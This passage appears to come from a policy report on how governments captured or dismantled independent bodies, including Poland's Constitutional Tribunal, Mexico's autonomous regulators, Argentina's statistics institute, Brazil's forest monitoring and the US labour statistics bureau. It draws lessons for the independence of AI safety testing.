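The EU's top court, the Court of Justice, went further on 18 December 2025, ten years after the first irregular elections. In *Commission v Poland* (2025), it held that the Tribunal was not an independent and impartial tribunal under EU law because of irregularities in the appointment of the three understudies and of Przyłębska as president. The judgment obliged Poland to fix the problem but, like the ruling on Hungary's data protection commissioner, did not put anyone else in office.

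Financial pressure had more effect, though mostly on institutions other than the Tribunal. The EU froze funds and fined Poland €1 million a day for ignoring a court order about a disciplinary chamber for judges. PiS replaced the chamber in 2022 but left the Tribunal unchanged. The judgments mattered most after PiS lost power, when its successors could cite them as a respectable reason to disregard the Tribunal, but the judgments did not cover how to govern without a constitutional court.

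### The dilemma of repair

Donald Tusk's centrist coalition took office in December 2023. Leaving the irregular appointments in place would mean accepting the original breach, but removing judges by a simple vote of parliament would repeat what PiS had done in November 2015. At a 2019 conference that Verfassungsblog (2022) describes, the American scholar Samuel Issacharoff had already warned Polish lawyers not to bend the law in the name of justice.

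The coalition first tried legislation. In March 2024 the Sejm resolved that the three 2015 appointments were flawed, and ministers proposed new rules for the Tribunal, including a waiting period before politicians could join it, and a constitutional amendment to start again with a new court. The amendment needed two-thirds of the Sejm, which the coalition could not reach without opposition votes. The coalition also lacked the president's support for the ordinary bills and the three-fifths of the Sejm needed to override a veto. President Duda sent a bill on the judicial council to the Tribunal, which blocked it. His successor Karol Nawrocki, also aligned with PiS, vetoed another in February 2026. Wojcik (2025), in *Poland’s Rule-of-Law Repair*, attributes the coalition's limited progress partly to these presidential powers.

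The coalition then tried to repair both bodies without new laws, and got much further with the council. Its judicial members' terms were due to end in May 2026. The Sejm kept the PiS election law but promised in a resolution to follow the judges' own choice. Sixty judges stood, and about 60 per cent of judges voted. The PiS law also entitled every parliamentary group to a place, so the coalition accepted two opposition nominees, one of them an architect of the PiS reforms, alongside thirteen of the judges' choices. The Tribunal tried to stop the vote by suspending the rule that let an absolute majority elect the members. But PiS boycotted the session, so the list won a three-fifths majority and passed under a rule the Tribunal had not suspended. Polskie Radio reported in *Supreme Court judge elected head of Poland’s judicial council* (2026) that the council met in June and elected Dariusz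 Zawistowski, one of the judges' choices, as chairman.

This repair was good but not secure, because the law is the same and only a resolution restricts whom the next majority can elect. President Nawrocki also still signs the appointments. The University of Wisconsin–Madison reports that he has rejected 46 judicial nominees and promised to block judges who question their colleagues' status.

### Two claims to one tribunal

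Tusk's government copied one of PiS's methods by refusing to publish the Tribunal's rulings, 85 of them by November 2026. It also left vacancies open until March 2026, when the Sejm elected six judges. Nawrocki swore in two of them. According to XYZ's *Dispute over the Constitutional Tribunal. Testing the boundaries*, his office explained that two vacancies had arisen during his presidency and that those two judges had stayed out of politics. The other four took an oath in parliament on 9 April, but the Tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, a former senior prosecutor close to PiS, turned them away.

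On 12 May the Tribunal ruled that a president may refuse to swear in judges in exceptional circumstances, and cited its December 2015 judgment as support. Boy (2026), in *The Decision of the Polish Constitutional Tribunal*, objects that the Tribunal had plainly said the opposite in that judgment. The coalition has the better argument on this point, because a president who can refuse judges over their public activity has the share in choosing the court that the Tribunal denied him in 2015.

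By September the Sejm had elected eight judges, and Nawrocki had refused five. On 30 October all eight entered the building under guard. Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, one of the five, claimed authority as the judge with the longest judicial service and suspended Święczkowski and his deputy for a month. She then called a general assembly, which needed two-thirds of the judges. Eight judges met that threshold only if the total was twelve rather than fifteen. Szczerbiak explains that her supporters got twelve by not counting the two suspended leaders and the last remaining understudy. In 2016 the Tribunal had also counted only the judges it regarded as able to sit, but it did so to hear a case, whereas this assembly was deciding who controlled the court.

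Other institutions have not settled the dispute. On 18 November the Supreme Court found that only judges sworn in in the president's presence can issue valid Tribunal rulings, and that those rulings take effect even if the government does not publish them. The justice minister replied that this resolution was also invalid because neo-judges had issued it, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish Supreme Court rejects government's position on Constitutional Tribunal* (2026). On 26 November a disciplinary panel of three new judges, two of whom Nawrocki had refused to swear in, suspended Święczkowski for twelve months. His lawyer objected that all three had a personal stake in the case, as Rzeczpospolita's *Zawieszenie Święczkowskiego. TK zarządził przerwę w czynnościach służbowych na 12 miesięcy* (2026) reports. Święczkowski still claims to be chief justice and calls the new judges "robed usurpers",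 as quoted in Notes from Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court announces 12-month suspension of chief justice* (2026).

The government defends all this as painful but necessary, because Święczkowski had kept out judges whom parliament had elected, the president would not sign reforms, and waiting would have left PiS with a veto over laws it could no longer vote down. The opposition calls it a coup. Both the president's refusal and the takeover look hard to justify. The coalition weakened its case in September by electing Maciej Berek, a former minister and close ally of Tusk. Two years earlier, it had proposed making politicians wait before joining the Tribunal. Joński warns that attempts to restore the court may leave Poland with two parallel tribunals, each accepted by one political camp. If PiS wins the 2027 election, it will inherit precedents for ignoring rulings, swearing in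 judges without the president and suspending the head of the court.

Repairing the council probably went better because the old members' terms were ending anyway, the coalition followed even the rules that helped its opponents, and council members do not have to take an oath before the president. Other countries can also let terms run out and follow rules that help their opponents, but only if they have time to wait.

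### Roosevelt's plan of 1937

PiS needed its allies to go along at each decisive step in Poland between 2015 and 2017, and they nearly always did. Franklin Roosevelt's allies, by contrast, did not go along with his plan to enlarge the Supreme Court, which had struck down major parts of his New Deal. He proposed the plan in February 1937, when he had just won 46 of the 48 states and Democrats held more than three-quarters of the Senate. It would have added one justice for every sitting justice over 70 who declined to retire, up to a total of fifteen. This was lawful, since Congress sets the size of the court and had changed it several times. Roosevelt said that the older justices could not keep up with their work.

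Roosevelt had not consulted his party's leaders in Congress about his court-packing bill. Burton Wheeler, a Democratic senator from Montana who had supported much of the New Deal, led the opposition, while Republicans mostly kept quiet so that the fight would stay among Democrats. Wheeler produced a letter in which Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes showed that the court was up to date with its cases. In June the Senate Judiciary Committee rejected the bill by ten votes to eight, with seven Democrats among the ten, and called it a "needless, futile and utterly dangerous abandonment of constitutional principle". In July the full Senate killed the bill by voting 70 to 20 to send it back to committee.

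Roosevelt's court-packing plan failed partly for reasons other than principle. In late March the court began upholding minimum wage and labour laws, and in May one of its conservative justices announced his retirement, so senators could oppose the plan without giving up the New Deal. The Senate majority leader, who had been keeping votes behind the plan, died in July. Roosevelt still got a friendly court, because ordinary vacancies let him appoint seven of the nine justices by 1941.

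Even so, the Democratic senators could defy Roosevelt because they had their own voters and six-year terms. When he campaigned against several of them in the 1938 primaries, most won. PiS deputies, by contrast, depended on the party leadership for their places on the ballot. President Duda had more freedom because he had his own mandate and could veto laws. In July 2017, after large street protests, he vetoed the first versions of the laws on the judicial council and the Supreme Court. He signed revised versions five months later. One of his conditions had been a three-fifths vote to choose the council's judges, but PiS added a fallback that let an absolute majority choose them.

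## Mexico: abolishing regulators that the constitution protected

PiS captured Poland's Constitutional Tribunal without the votes to amend the constitution. In Mexico, the ruling party, Morena, and its allies had those votes and used them in late 2024 to abolish seven public bodies at once. Three of the seven had constitutional autonomy, as the civil society group Data Cívica explains in *Análisis de la propuesta de reforma constitucional de los órganos autónomos*. These were the telecommunications regulator IFT, the competition authority Cofece, and INAI, which enforced freedom of information and data protection. The other four were two energy regulators, an agency that evaluated social policy, and one that evaluated education.

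### Why Mexico put regulators in its constitution

Before 2013, Mexico's telecommunications regulator belonged to the communications ministry and its competition commission to the economy ministry. Both had to regulate powerful companies, above all Carlos Slim's América Móvil, which had most of the country's phone lines. In 2013 the three largest parties agreed on a constitutional amendment that took both regulators out of the ministries, and an amendment in 2014 did the same for INAI.

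Under the new status, the president could not instruct the commissioners, dismiss them or return their agency to a ministry by decree or ordinary law. IFT and Cofece each had seven commissioners with staggered nine-year terms, and candidates had to pass an exam before the president could nominate them. The Senate chose INAI's seven commissioners, subject to a presidential veto, and INAI could order a government department to release documents. The US think tank CSIS finds that telecoms became cheaper and more competitive after the reform, in *Mexico's Telecommunications Sector Competitiveness amid a Changing Economic Landscape*.

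### Empty seats at INAI

INAI's board needed five of its seven members to decide an appeal. In March 2023, President Andrés Manuel López Obrador vetoed the Senate's choices for two seats that had been empty for about a year. A third seat fell vacant on 31 March, leaving four commissioners. Citizens could still appeal when a ministry refused them information, but the board could not rule on their appeals.

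In April the Supreme Court refused to let INAI's board meet with four members, according to Mexico News Daily's *Transparency agency still out of action after failed legal challenge*. Ricardo Monreal, Morena's leader in the Senate, announced a deal to fill one seat, which would have restored the quorum. But his party withheld its support, and opposition senators occupied the rostrum in protest, according to *Scuffle erupts in Senate after key INAI vote deal falls apart*. On 18 May, while INAI still could not hear appeals, López Obrador issued a decree restricting information about public works.

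A chamber of the Supreme Court suspended the quorum rule on 23 August by three votes to one (Galicia, *INAI resumes its activities following a Supreme Court's temporary injunction*, 2023). The board had been unable to meet for 151 days, and 5,994 cases were waiting (Soto Guerrero and Uvalle Berrones, *Distorsión del derecho de acceso a la información pública*, 2024). In October the full court ruled that the Senate had failed in its duty and ordered it to fill the seats during the current session (SCJN, *La Corte autoriza al Pleno del INAI para que provisionalmente pueda sesionar*, 2023). The Senate never did, and INAI still had four commissioners when it closed in 2025.

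LatinNews' *MEXICO* (2023) reports that critics called this deliberate sabotage. They are probably right. A dispute over candidates could explain a delay, but Morena rejected even the single appointment that would have let the board work. The constitution specified who should choose the commissioners but provided no remedy if nobody did. Because the quorum was fixed, three vacancies were enough to shut the board down completely.

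IFT also had vacancies. AT&T, which competes with América Móvil and so had an interest in strong regulation, complained in *A Long Way To Go* that the missing commissioners were hampering IFT's work.

### The amendment of 2024

López Obrador proposed abolishing the seven bodies on 5 February 2024, in the last year of his presidency, when his coalition lacked the two-thirds majorities it needed. That June, Claudia Sheinbaum won the presidential election for Morena, and the coalition won almost three-quarters of the seats in the lower house with just over half the vote. It was still one vote short of two-thirds in the Senate, as Bloomberg (2024) reported in November.

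The lower house approved the bill in general on 20 November 2024 by 347 votes to 128, and an amended text the next day by 332 to 119. The Senate passed it on 28 November by 86 to 42, which was exactly the two-thirds required, according to Mexico News Daily's *Goodbye INAI*. Twenty-one state legislatures then approved it, according to Energy Magazine, and Sheinbaum published the decree on 20 December.

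The government's main arguments were cost and duplication. The bill described a "golden bureaucracy" doing work that ministries could do. Senado de la República's *Dictamen de las Comisiones Unidas de Puntos Constitucionales, y de Estudios Legislativos* (2024), the committee report on the bill, put the seven bodies' budgets from 2018 to 2024 at 32.3 billion pesos. López Obrador had compared that sum with about 5.4 million two-monthly pension payments. The lower house also argued that the bodies had served privileged groups instead of the public. Monreal, by then Morena's leader in the lower house, declined to call the bodies corrupt and said only that they had served their purpose.

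The duplication argument has some merit, because IFT and Cofece both enforced competition law and had sometimes disputed which was responsible for digital markets. The cost argument is much weaker. López Obrador had spoken of saving 100 billion pesos a year, according to PYMNTS's *Mexico Moves Forward with Reform to Eliminate Key Regulators, Including Competition Watchdog* (2024). The Senate committees' own figures put the seven bodies' combined budget for 2024 at about 5 billion pesos, and most of their work would still cost money after it moved to other offices. Noemí Luna, an opposition leader, replied that the autonomous bodies took less than 1 per cent of public spending (Pulse News Mexico's *Deputies Proceed with Government Absorption of Autonomous Bodies*, 2024).

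The critics' more serious objection was that the government would now supervise itself. Sheinbaum argued that the government could handle information requests, monopolies and energy markets more efficiently, while investors and other critics feared favouritism and secrecy, according to the Associated Press (2024).

Constitutional status gave these bodies some protection. López Obrador had wanted to abolish several of them for years, but his coalition could not do it during his presidency. The protection lasted only until a coalition had the votes to amend the constitution, and one senator's vote decided that. The courts could not protect the bodies either, because an amendment of October 2024 had barred legal challenges to constitutional amendments, much as Hungary had in 2013. Mexico's electoral system, like Hungary's, also made the constitution easier to change than a two-thirds rule suggests.

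### What replaced them

INAI closed in March 2025, when a new transparency law took effect. Laws published on 16 July 2025 set up the successors to Cofece and IFT, and the new bodies took over that October.

| Abolished body | Successor | Independence from the government |
|---|---|---|
| INAI | Transparencia para el Pueblo, inside the anti-corruption ministry; internal control offices in Congress, the courts and other autonomous bodies | No single outside body; each branch mostly hears appeals against itself |
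| Cofece | National Antimonopoly Commission (CNA), attached to the economy ministry | Technical and operational independence, with its own legal personality and assets |
| IFT | Telecommunications Regulatory Commission (CRT), inside the federal digital agency; CNA for competition matters | Partial, with five commissioners |
| Energy regulators CRE and CNH | Energy ministry and a new commission under it | Little |
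| Coneval, which measured poverty | INEGI, the national statistics institute | INEGI has its own constitutional autonomy |
| Mejoredu, which evaluated education | Education ministry | None |

The constitutional decree, *Decreto por el que se reforman, adicionan y derogan diversas disposiciones* (Diario Oficial de la Federación, 2024), provides for the independence of only one of the new authorities, the competition commission. It also requires the commission to separate the officials who investigate from those who decide. The decree gave most telecommunications regulation directly to the executive. According to the legal guide Chambers, the Senate added the CRT only in 2025, after public discussions of the telecommunications bill. The CRT is an *órgano desconcentrado*, a unit with some autonomy within a larger government department, as the telecommunications regulator was before 2013.

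### Did the trade agreement make the difference?

Mexico's trade agreement with the United States and Canada, the USMCA, could explain why competition and telecommunications regulation kept some independence when transparency oversight did not. Mexico Business News quotes a footnote to the agreement's telecommunications chapter that describes Mexico's regulator as "autonomous from the Executive Branch of government". According to the International Trade Administration's *Competition Policy* (2023), the competition chapter requires each country to maintain laws against anticompetitive conduct. The agreement does not require an independent body for freedom of information.

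The best evidence for this explanation is Monreal's stated reason for amending the bill. The original bill would have moved Cofece's work to the economy ministry and IFT's to the infrastructure ministry. On 21 November 2024 the lower house accepted his amendment creating an independent technical authority for competition. He said he wanted to prevent complaints from the USMCA countries (Cámara de Diputados, *La reserva al dictamen sobre extinción de órganos autónomos cuida la firma*, 2024). The timing also fits, because the three countries were due to review the agreement in 2026 and the US Chamber of Commerce had already warned of trade disputes.

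But treaty obligations alone do not explain the pattern. Tatiana Clouthier, an earlier economy minister, had said that López Obrador would keep both IFT and Cofece autonomous because of the USMCA (Vanguardia's *Cofece e IFT seguirán y con autonomía, afirma Tatiana Clouthier*). He later proposed abolishing them, and claimed in his bill that it complied with the agreement even before anyone had added an independent authority. The agreement was most explicit about telecommunications, but the telecommunications regulator received weaker guarantees than the competition commission.

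The energy regulators are the clearest counterexample. The Mexican think tank IMCO (2024) pointed out that the USMCA also requires impartial regulation of state-owned companies, but Mexico put energy regulation under the ministry responsible for Pemex and CFE, the state oil and electricity companies. Poverty measurement went to an autonomous institute, although the trade agreement did not require it.

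A better explanation combines the treaty with what the government and foreign companies each wanted. State control of energy was central to Morena's programme, so the government had a strong reason to risk a dispute over it. The government had less to lose from an independent competition commission, and foreign investors had more to gain from one. INAI mainly served Mexican journalists and citizens, who could not threaten trade sanctions.

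The USMCA therefore probably worked as a partial external anchor for competition policy. It influenced how much independence the new body had, but did not save the old bodies or their commissioners' terms. The link is less certain for the CRT, because the evidence is a wiki entry, *Telecommunications Regulatory Commission*, which attributes the CRT's creation to concern about the agreement and is weaker evidence than Monreal's own statement. For AI, a trade agreement would probably do more to protect foreign developers from unfair treatment than to protect independent safety testing, unless trading partners included testing in the agreement.

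The treaty partners can still press for more. Opportimes reports that in December 2025 the Business Roundtable, an association of US chief executives, called for the treaty review to restore an independent telecommunications regulator. El Economista's *El Imco ve una revisión del T-MEC prolongada hasta 2027* (2026) reports that in June 2026 IMCO expected the review to continue into 2027.

### The successors to late 2026

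Citizens have rarely won appeals under the new transparency system. Civil society organisations calculated that only 2.4 per cent of appeals succeeded after INAI closed, as Sustaita (2026) reports in *Tribunal obliga a LitioMx a transparentar información que clasificó como reservada*. By August 2026 the control offices of the two houses of Congress had resolved at least 125 appeals without overturning a single refusal, according to Vanguardia's *Sin INAI, el Congreso batea a los ciudadanos* (2026).

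Weak or badly prepared appeals could explain part of these results, and the first figure comes from groups with a stake in the debate. But these reasons don't easily explain why no appeals succeeded in Congress. Citizens can still sue, and a court did order LitioMx, the state lithium company, to release information it had classified. However, suing takes much more time and money than appealing to INAI, which was free.

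The competition commission has done better. The specialists Martínez (2026) interviewed for *Comisión antimonopolio mantiene su autonomía* agreed that the commission had made technical decisions without political interference in its first year. They credited this partly to Andrea Marván, who had led Cofece and stayed on to lead the new commission. The specialists included the head of a business group's competition committee and a partner in a consultancy, so they knew the commission's work well but were not disinterested. One year is also little evidence of how the commission would treat a case in which the government badly wanted a particular result.

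Its budget is a more immediate problem. In September 2026 the government proposed 407 million pesos for 2027, which is 48 per cent less in real terms than Cofece spent in 2024, according to El Economista's *Gobierno propone reducir a la mitad el presupuesto antimonopolios* (2026). But the commission has also taken over competition in telecommunications, must finish investigations in 450 days instead of 600, and has to review more mergers because reporting thresholds are lower. One is the proposed combination of the airlines Viva and Volaris, which would carry about three-quarters of passengers on scheduled domestic flights. The commission has kept its leader and much of its expertise, but a budget cut of this size could weaken its investigations even if its legal independence does not change.

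Private energy companies began to withdraw before Mexico abolished its regulators. El Economista's *Competencia en energía, clave para ratificación del T-MEC* (2026) reports that many had left fuel distribution and sales, or scaled back, over the previous five years because regulation favoured Pemex. For most of that time the old energy regulator still existed and was formally separate from the ministry.

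## Argentina and Brazil: pressure on agencies that only measure

Coneval and Mejoredu, two of the seven bodies that Mexico abolished, had no power over anyone, and ministers could ignore findings they disliked. Most AI safety institutes are in much the same position, so their influence depends on people believing what they publish.

Statistical offices and environmental monitors are closer precedents for AI safety institutes than courts or licensing authorities are, because they have worked under these conditions for decades. An inflation figure can embarrass a government as badly as a court ruling can, but the people who calculate it usually work for that government.

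### How Argentina took over its price index

Argentina's statistics institute, INDEC, had a strong reputation before 2007 but little legal protection. It was a semi-autonomous unit of the economy ministry, and the government chose its head. Inflation became politically sensitive in 2006, after it passed 12 per cent a year and price controls failed to contain it.

Guillermo Moreno, the secretary for domestic commerce, had no authority over INDEC but began pressing its staff for the list of shops where it collected prices, which the law kept secret. A government that knows the shops can lower the index by holding prices down in those shops alone, while prices elsewhere keep rising. An INDEC technician quoted by La Nación said that shopkeepers had reported visits from Moreno's inspectors just after the price collectors left. Graciela Bevacqua, who had run the index for ten years, says Moreno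 also asked her to leave out the decimals, according to MercoPress (2012). That would turn monthly inflation of 1.9 per cent, which compounds to about 25 per cent a year, into 1 per cent, which compounds to less than 13.

In January 2007 the government installed Beatriz Paglieri, an ally of Moreno, at INDEC. *Alegato Causa N° 5197/2007 Manipulación de datos en el INDEC* (Luciani and Ipohorski Lenkiewicz, 2024), the prosecutors' closing argument in the later trial, lists the internal weekly estimates of that month's inflation. The estimate was 2.1 per cent in the third week, fell to 1.5 per cent once Paglieri arrived, and ended at 1.1 per cent after the government pushed aside Bevacqua and her superior. A presidential decree then gave Paglieri Bevacqua's job.

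INDEC published the January index on 5 February, and economists spotted problems within days. For recreation, INDEC had used official prices instead of its own sample. For private health insurance, it counted a 2 per cent rise, which applied only to customers who accepted new charges. Customers who kept their existing plan had to pay 20 per cent more. One economist told La Nación which clause of INDEC's published method the recreation change had broken. Having published rules made the manipulation easy to detect, although it did not prevent it.

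The government then removed more of the people and information that could expose it. INDEC's director resigned in March, citing his health (LatinFinance, 2007). Days after the presidential election that October, the government dismissed four more employees for "disloyalty", according to GlobalCapital's *Argentine voters elected a new president last week*. In April 2008 INDEC stopped publishing the prices of individual goods, so outsiders could no longer recalculate the index from its data. Berumen and Beker, in *Argentina. An update on credibility in CPI and other Official Statistics*, cite a University of Buenos Aires report that almost a third of the technical and professional staff eventually had three years' experience or less.

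### Checking the index from outside

INDEC put inflation in 2007 at 8.5 per cent, while a group of its displaced experts estimated 22 per cent (MercoPress, *Argentina's statistics reliability again on the spotlight*, 2008). The government dismissed such estimates as based on small, unrepresentative samples. Cavallo (*Online and Official Price Indexes*, 2013) answered that objection with a much larger sample.

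Alberto Cavallo, an Argentine economist at MIT, used software to record every price on the website of a large supermarket in each of five Latin American countries, every day from October 2007 to March 2011. The average shop listed about 20,000 products. For each category of goods, such as milk or eggs, he calculated the average daily price change as a geometric mean:

$$R_{t}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{p_{i,t}}{p_{i,t-1}}\right)^{1/n}$$

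Here $p_{i,t}$ is the price of product $i$ on day $t$, and $n$ is the number of products in the category. He multiplied the daily changes together to get an index for each category, then combined the categories using the weights in the official consumer price index. The weights kept milk, which came in 781 varieties in Argentina, from dominating the index. Venezuela's data did not fit the official categories, so its index was unweighted. He compared the results with the official figures for food, drink and household goods.

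The method worked well in the other four countries. In Chile, average annual inflation was 3.00 per cent online and 3.19 per cent officially. In Venezuela, it was 27.43 per cent online and 29.38 per cent officially. In Argentina, however, it was 20.14 per cent online but only 8.38 per cent officially. Over the whole period, online prices in Argentina more than doubled, while the official index rose by 35 per cent.

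A single supermarket might be unusual, so Cavallo repeated the exercise with a smaller online shop for richer customers. He also used only goods under price controls, and then only the 45 foods in INDEC's basket for measuring extreme poverty. The gap remained large each time. The false prices also distorted other statistics. The official poverty rate was 9.9 per cent of the population, but it was 25.9 per cent when calculated with the online prices.

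The official series rose and fell at the same times as the online one but by much less, and an index calculated using a third of the online inflation rate closely matched the official one. Cavallo inferred that officials were probably altering the totals, which only a few people saw, rather than thousands of individual prices. But they may have altered individual prices too. The prosecutors describe caps written into INDEC's software, and a union study found INDEC pricing a kilogram of beef at 11.92 pesos when shops charged 35.

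Cavallo was not entirely disinterested. His work also led to PriceStats, a private company that estimates inflation from online prices, according to his site Inflación Verdadera. But it is hard to believe that a flaw in his method would produce an error this large only in Argentina.

### Fines, legislators and the IMF

From February 2011 the government fined economists who published their own inflation estimates. According to the American Statistical Association, the fines were 500,000 pesos (about US$125,000) and were imposed under a law from the military dictatorship. The law was meant to stop misleading advertising. Consultancies received letters, quoted in GlobalCapital's *ARGENTINA*, saying that errors in their inflation figures could deceive shoppers. Bevacqua, who by then produced her own index, was among the targets.

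The fines stopped private forecasters from publishing their estimates. Some gave them instead to opposition legislators, who announced the average each month without naming the contributors. According to Notife's *IPC Congreso*, the legislators relied on their parliamentary immunity, which the forecasters lacked. Other figures came from people the government could not easily fine. PriceStats was based in the United States, and The Economist switched to its figures in February 2012. Almost a hundred women in poor districts around Buenos Aires recorded prices in local shops and found that basic foods had become 25 per cent more expensive in ten months.

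Argentina's official inflation figures seem to have fooled few people. *Citizens not fooled by inflation statistics*, in UCLA Anderson Review, describes research that found citizens were good at seeing through them, and the government itself raised the minimum wage by about 25 per cent in both 2011 and 2012. *Battles over numbers* (Daniel and Lanata Briones, 2019) argues that the loss of trust and the rival indices seriously undermined the government's ability to control inflation. Even so, the manipulation went on for almost nine years, so the rival indices did far more to keep the public from being misled than to protect INDEC.

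The International Monetary Fund was the main external check on Argentina's statistics. Members must give the Fund accurate data, and on 1 February 2013 the IMF (2013) censured Argentina for breaching that obligation, the first time it had censured any country for this. Argentina missed the Fund's deadline of 29 September, but announced a new national price index for early 2014. The new index showed much higher inflation at first, then fell below the legislators' figure again. For 2014, INDEC reported 23.9 per cent and the legislators reported 38.5 per cent. The censure forced the government to change its index, but did not stop it from interfering with the statisticians. The Fund had little to threaten Argentina with, because the country had repaid its IMF loans in 2006.

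### Rebuilding INDEC

INDEC recovered only after the government lost the 2015 election. The new president, Mauricio Macri, appointed Jorge Todesca, an economist whose consultancy Moreno had fined, to lead it, and Bevacqua returned as technical director. In January 2016 the government declared a statistical emergency. INDEC suspended its price index until June and referred users to the Buenos Aires city and San Luis province indices in the meantime. The new leadership removed Bevacqua on 16 February, LatinNews reports. The IMF lifted its censure in November. Repairing the index took about six months even with a willing government and experienced staff.

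The courts were far slower. A court convicted Moreno in 2024, and in May 2025 an appeal court upheld his suspended three-year prison sentence and six-year ban from public office, according to La Voz. The appeal ruling came eighteen years after Bevacqua's removal, too late to deter anyone involved.

INDEC's legal position remained weak. In February 2026 its head, Marco Lavagna, resigned days before INDEC was due to launch an updated price index, which would have replaced spending patterns from 2004 with those from a 2017–18 survey. Economy minister Luis Caputo postponed the update until disinflation was "consolidated" and said it would make almost no difference (MercoPress, 2026). The American Statistical Association's *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation* (2026) called this interference.

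The postponement was much milder than what happened in 2007, because INDEC kept applying its published method. Outsiders could also study the old basket's effect, as González-Rozada (2026) did that month in *Sesgo de obsolescencia en la canasta del Índice de Precios al Consumidor*, using data from the two household surveys. But a minister had decided when statisticians could correct a known weakness. By late September the new index had no launch date, and President Javier Milei was saying that INDEC's seasonally adjusted figures on economic activity "measure badly", according to Política Argentina's *Los cuestionamientos de Milei al INDEC reavivan los temores por la autonomía* (2026). Agustín Salvia, who runs a rival poverty survey at a Catholic university, complained in December that INDEC was not autonomous but "like a secretariat", as quoted in Ámbito's *Agustín Salvia cuestionó la metodología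 del INDEC y advirtió*.

### Brazil's forest data

Brazil's space research institute, INPE, also had little legal protection because it was part of the science ministry. It runs two systems for monitoring the Amazon. DETER issues frequent alerts so that environmental inspectors can act quickly. PRODES, which dates from 1988, uses sharper satellite images to measure the area cleared each year, counted from August to July.

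DETER alerts for June 2019 covered 88 per cent more land than a year earlier. President Jair Bolsonaro, who wanted more farming and mining in the Amazon, told foreign journalists on 19 July that the figures were false. He suggested that INPE's director, the physicist Ricardo Galvão, might be working for a non-governmental organisation. Galvão publicly called the president's behaviour cowardly and defended the data. On 2 August the science minister dismissed him, about a year before his four-year term was due to end.

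The government had one reasonable criticism. Clouds can hide clearings for months, so some of the June alerts were for trees felled earlier. INPE itself warned against using DETER to measure the exact area cleared in a month. But the annual survey, PRODES, recorded 10,129 square kilometres of clearing in the year to July 2019, compared with 7,536 the year before. Clearing had risen by about 34 per cent, so Bolsonaro was wrong about the trend, although the June figure alone had made it look steeper.

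INPE kept publishing the PRODES series after Galvão left, and there is no sign that anyone altered it. Recorded deforestation rose to about 13,000 square kilometres in the year to July 2021, the most since 2006. Figures this bad for the government suggest that it was unable to change them.

INPE also faced other kinds of interference. In July 2020, days after another bad set of alerts, the ministry removed Lubia Vinhas, who oversaw the forest monitoring, and called the move part of a reorganisation. The 2021 annual report was dated 27 October but came out on 18 November, just after the UN climate conference in Glasgow. INPE also warned that it was running out of money to monitor the Cerrado, the savanna south and east of the Amazon.

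### Why INPE's figures survived

Open satellite data are probably the most important reason. The United States has given away images from its Landsat satellites since 2008, and INPE published its methods and its maps of each clearing. Imazon, a Brazilian research institute, already ran a separate alert system, and researchers at the University of Maryland mapped tree loss worldwide. Their totals differed from INPE's, partly because they defined forest loss differently, but a false decline would have stood out. Anyone could compare a suspicious patch of INPE's map with a photograph of the same place.

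INPE's scientists probably also helped protect its data. Argentina's government replaced the people who calculated the index, while Brazil's mostly changed the managers above them. Galvão's temporary successor was an air force officer, but he had trained in remote sensing at INPE. The analysts kept their jobs and had scientific reputations to protect, so an order to falsify the maps would probably have leaked.

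Another possibility is that Bolsonaro's government never tried very hard to falsify its forest data. Argentina's government saved money on inflation-linked bonds by understating inflation, while Brazil's had no comparable financial motive. It could pursue its policy by weakening environmental enforcement and disputing the numbers. Foreign buyers and donors were also watching, and would have had more reason to worry if INPE's data had become unreliable. We can't separate these explanations with only one case. Argentina does show that outside replication is not enough to stop falsification, since its government kept understating inflation long after independent economists had exposed the false index.

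Credible data did not stop deforestation either. Annual clearing rose by more than 70 per cent between 2018 and 2021 while INPE measured it accurately.

### The US labour statistics commissioner

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that employers had added just 73,000 jobs in July and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Donald Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and accused her, without evidence, of manipulating the figures. The Senate had confirmed her by 86 votes to 8 (Fortune, 2025). Commissioners have four-year terms, but the law does not limit the president's power to remove them.

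The BLS bases its early estimates on the employers who have replied and updates them as more replies arrive, so large revisions are poor evidence of fraud, though they are a fair reason to ask whether a survey needs improving. The July number that provoked the dismissal barely changed, and later stood at 72,000, according to Newsday (2026).

The bureau kept publishing unwelcome news under its deputy, a career official. Its next report showed only 22,000 new jobs in August and revised June to a loss, the first monthly fall since 2020. Meanwhile, Trump nominated E.J. Antoni to lead the bureau. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation, had advocated publishing jobs data quarterly instead of monthly. Several Republican senators refused to meet him, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses*. The White House withdrew the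 nomination and admitted that he lacked the votes, according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Pulls Antoni’s Nomination for Head of BLS* (2025).

The next nominee, Brett Matsumoto, had worked at the BLS since 2015. He told senators in June 2026 that he did not believe anyone had fabricated the bureau's data (Miami Herald, 2026). The Senate confirmed him by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*).

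Senate confirmation therefore did some good, although it depended on a few senators from the president's own party. Matsumoto is still under threat after his appointment, since he also knows why his predecessor lost her job. Lack of resources may be a more immediate danger to the figures than falsification. It had already led the BLS to stop collecting prices in three cities before the dismissal.

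### Why AI models are harder to recheck

| Agency | Government's action | Figures falsified? | What outsiders could use to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| INDEC, 2007–2015 | Replaced the price team, withheld item prices and fined critics | Yes | Shop and online prices, but publishing estimates in Argentina became risky |
| INPE, from 2019 | Dismissed the director and later a senior manager | No sign of it | Free satellite images and INPE's own maps |
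| BLS, from 2025 | Dismissed the commissioner | No sign of it | Private payroll data and state unemployment claims, which give only a partial check |
| INDEC, 2026 | Postponed a better index | No sign of it | Household survey data |

Three of these four cases involved no apparent falsification, even though none of the agencies had strong legal protection. In those three, most of the staff stayed in place and outsiders had at least some independent evidence. In the fourth, Argentina after 2007, the government removed the staff and tried to suppress the independent evidence.

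Outsiders can recheck measurements of prices and forest cover because no one controls all the evidence. If one supermarket blocks a researcher, the researcher can collect prices at others, and satellite archives show what a forest looked like five years ago. An unreleased AI model exists only on computers its developer controls, so the developer decides who may test it, for how long and with which safeguards switched off. The developer may also have changed the model by the time anyone asks for a second test. Some results, such as how much a model could help someone make a weapon, are too dangerous to publish in full.

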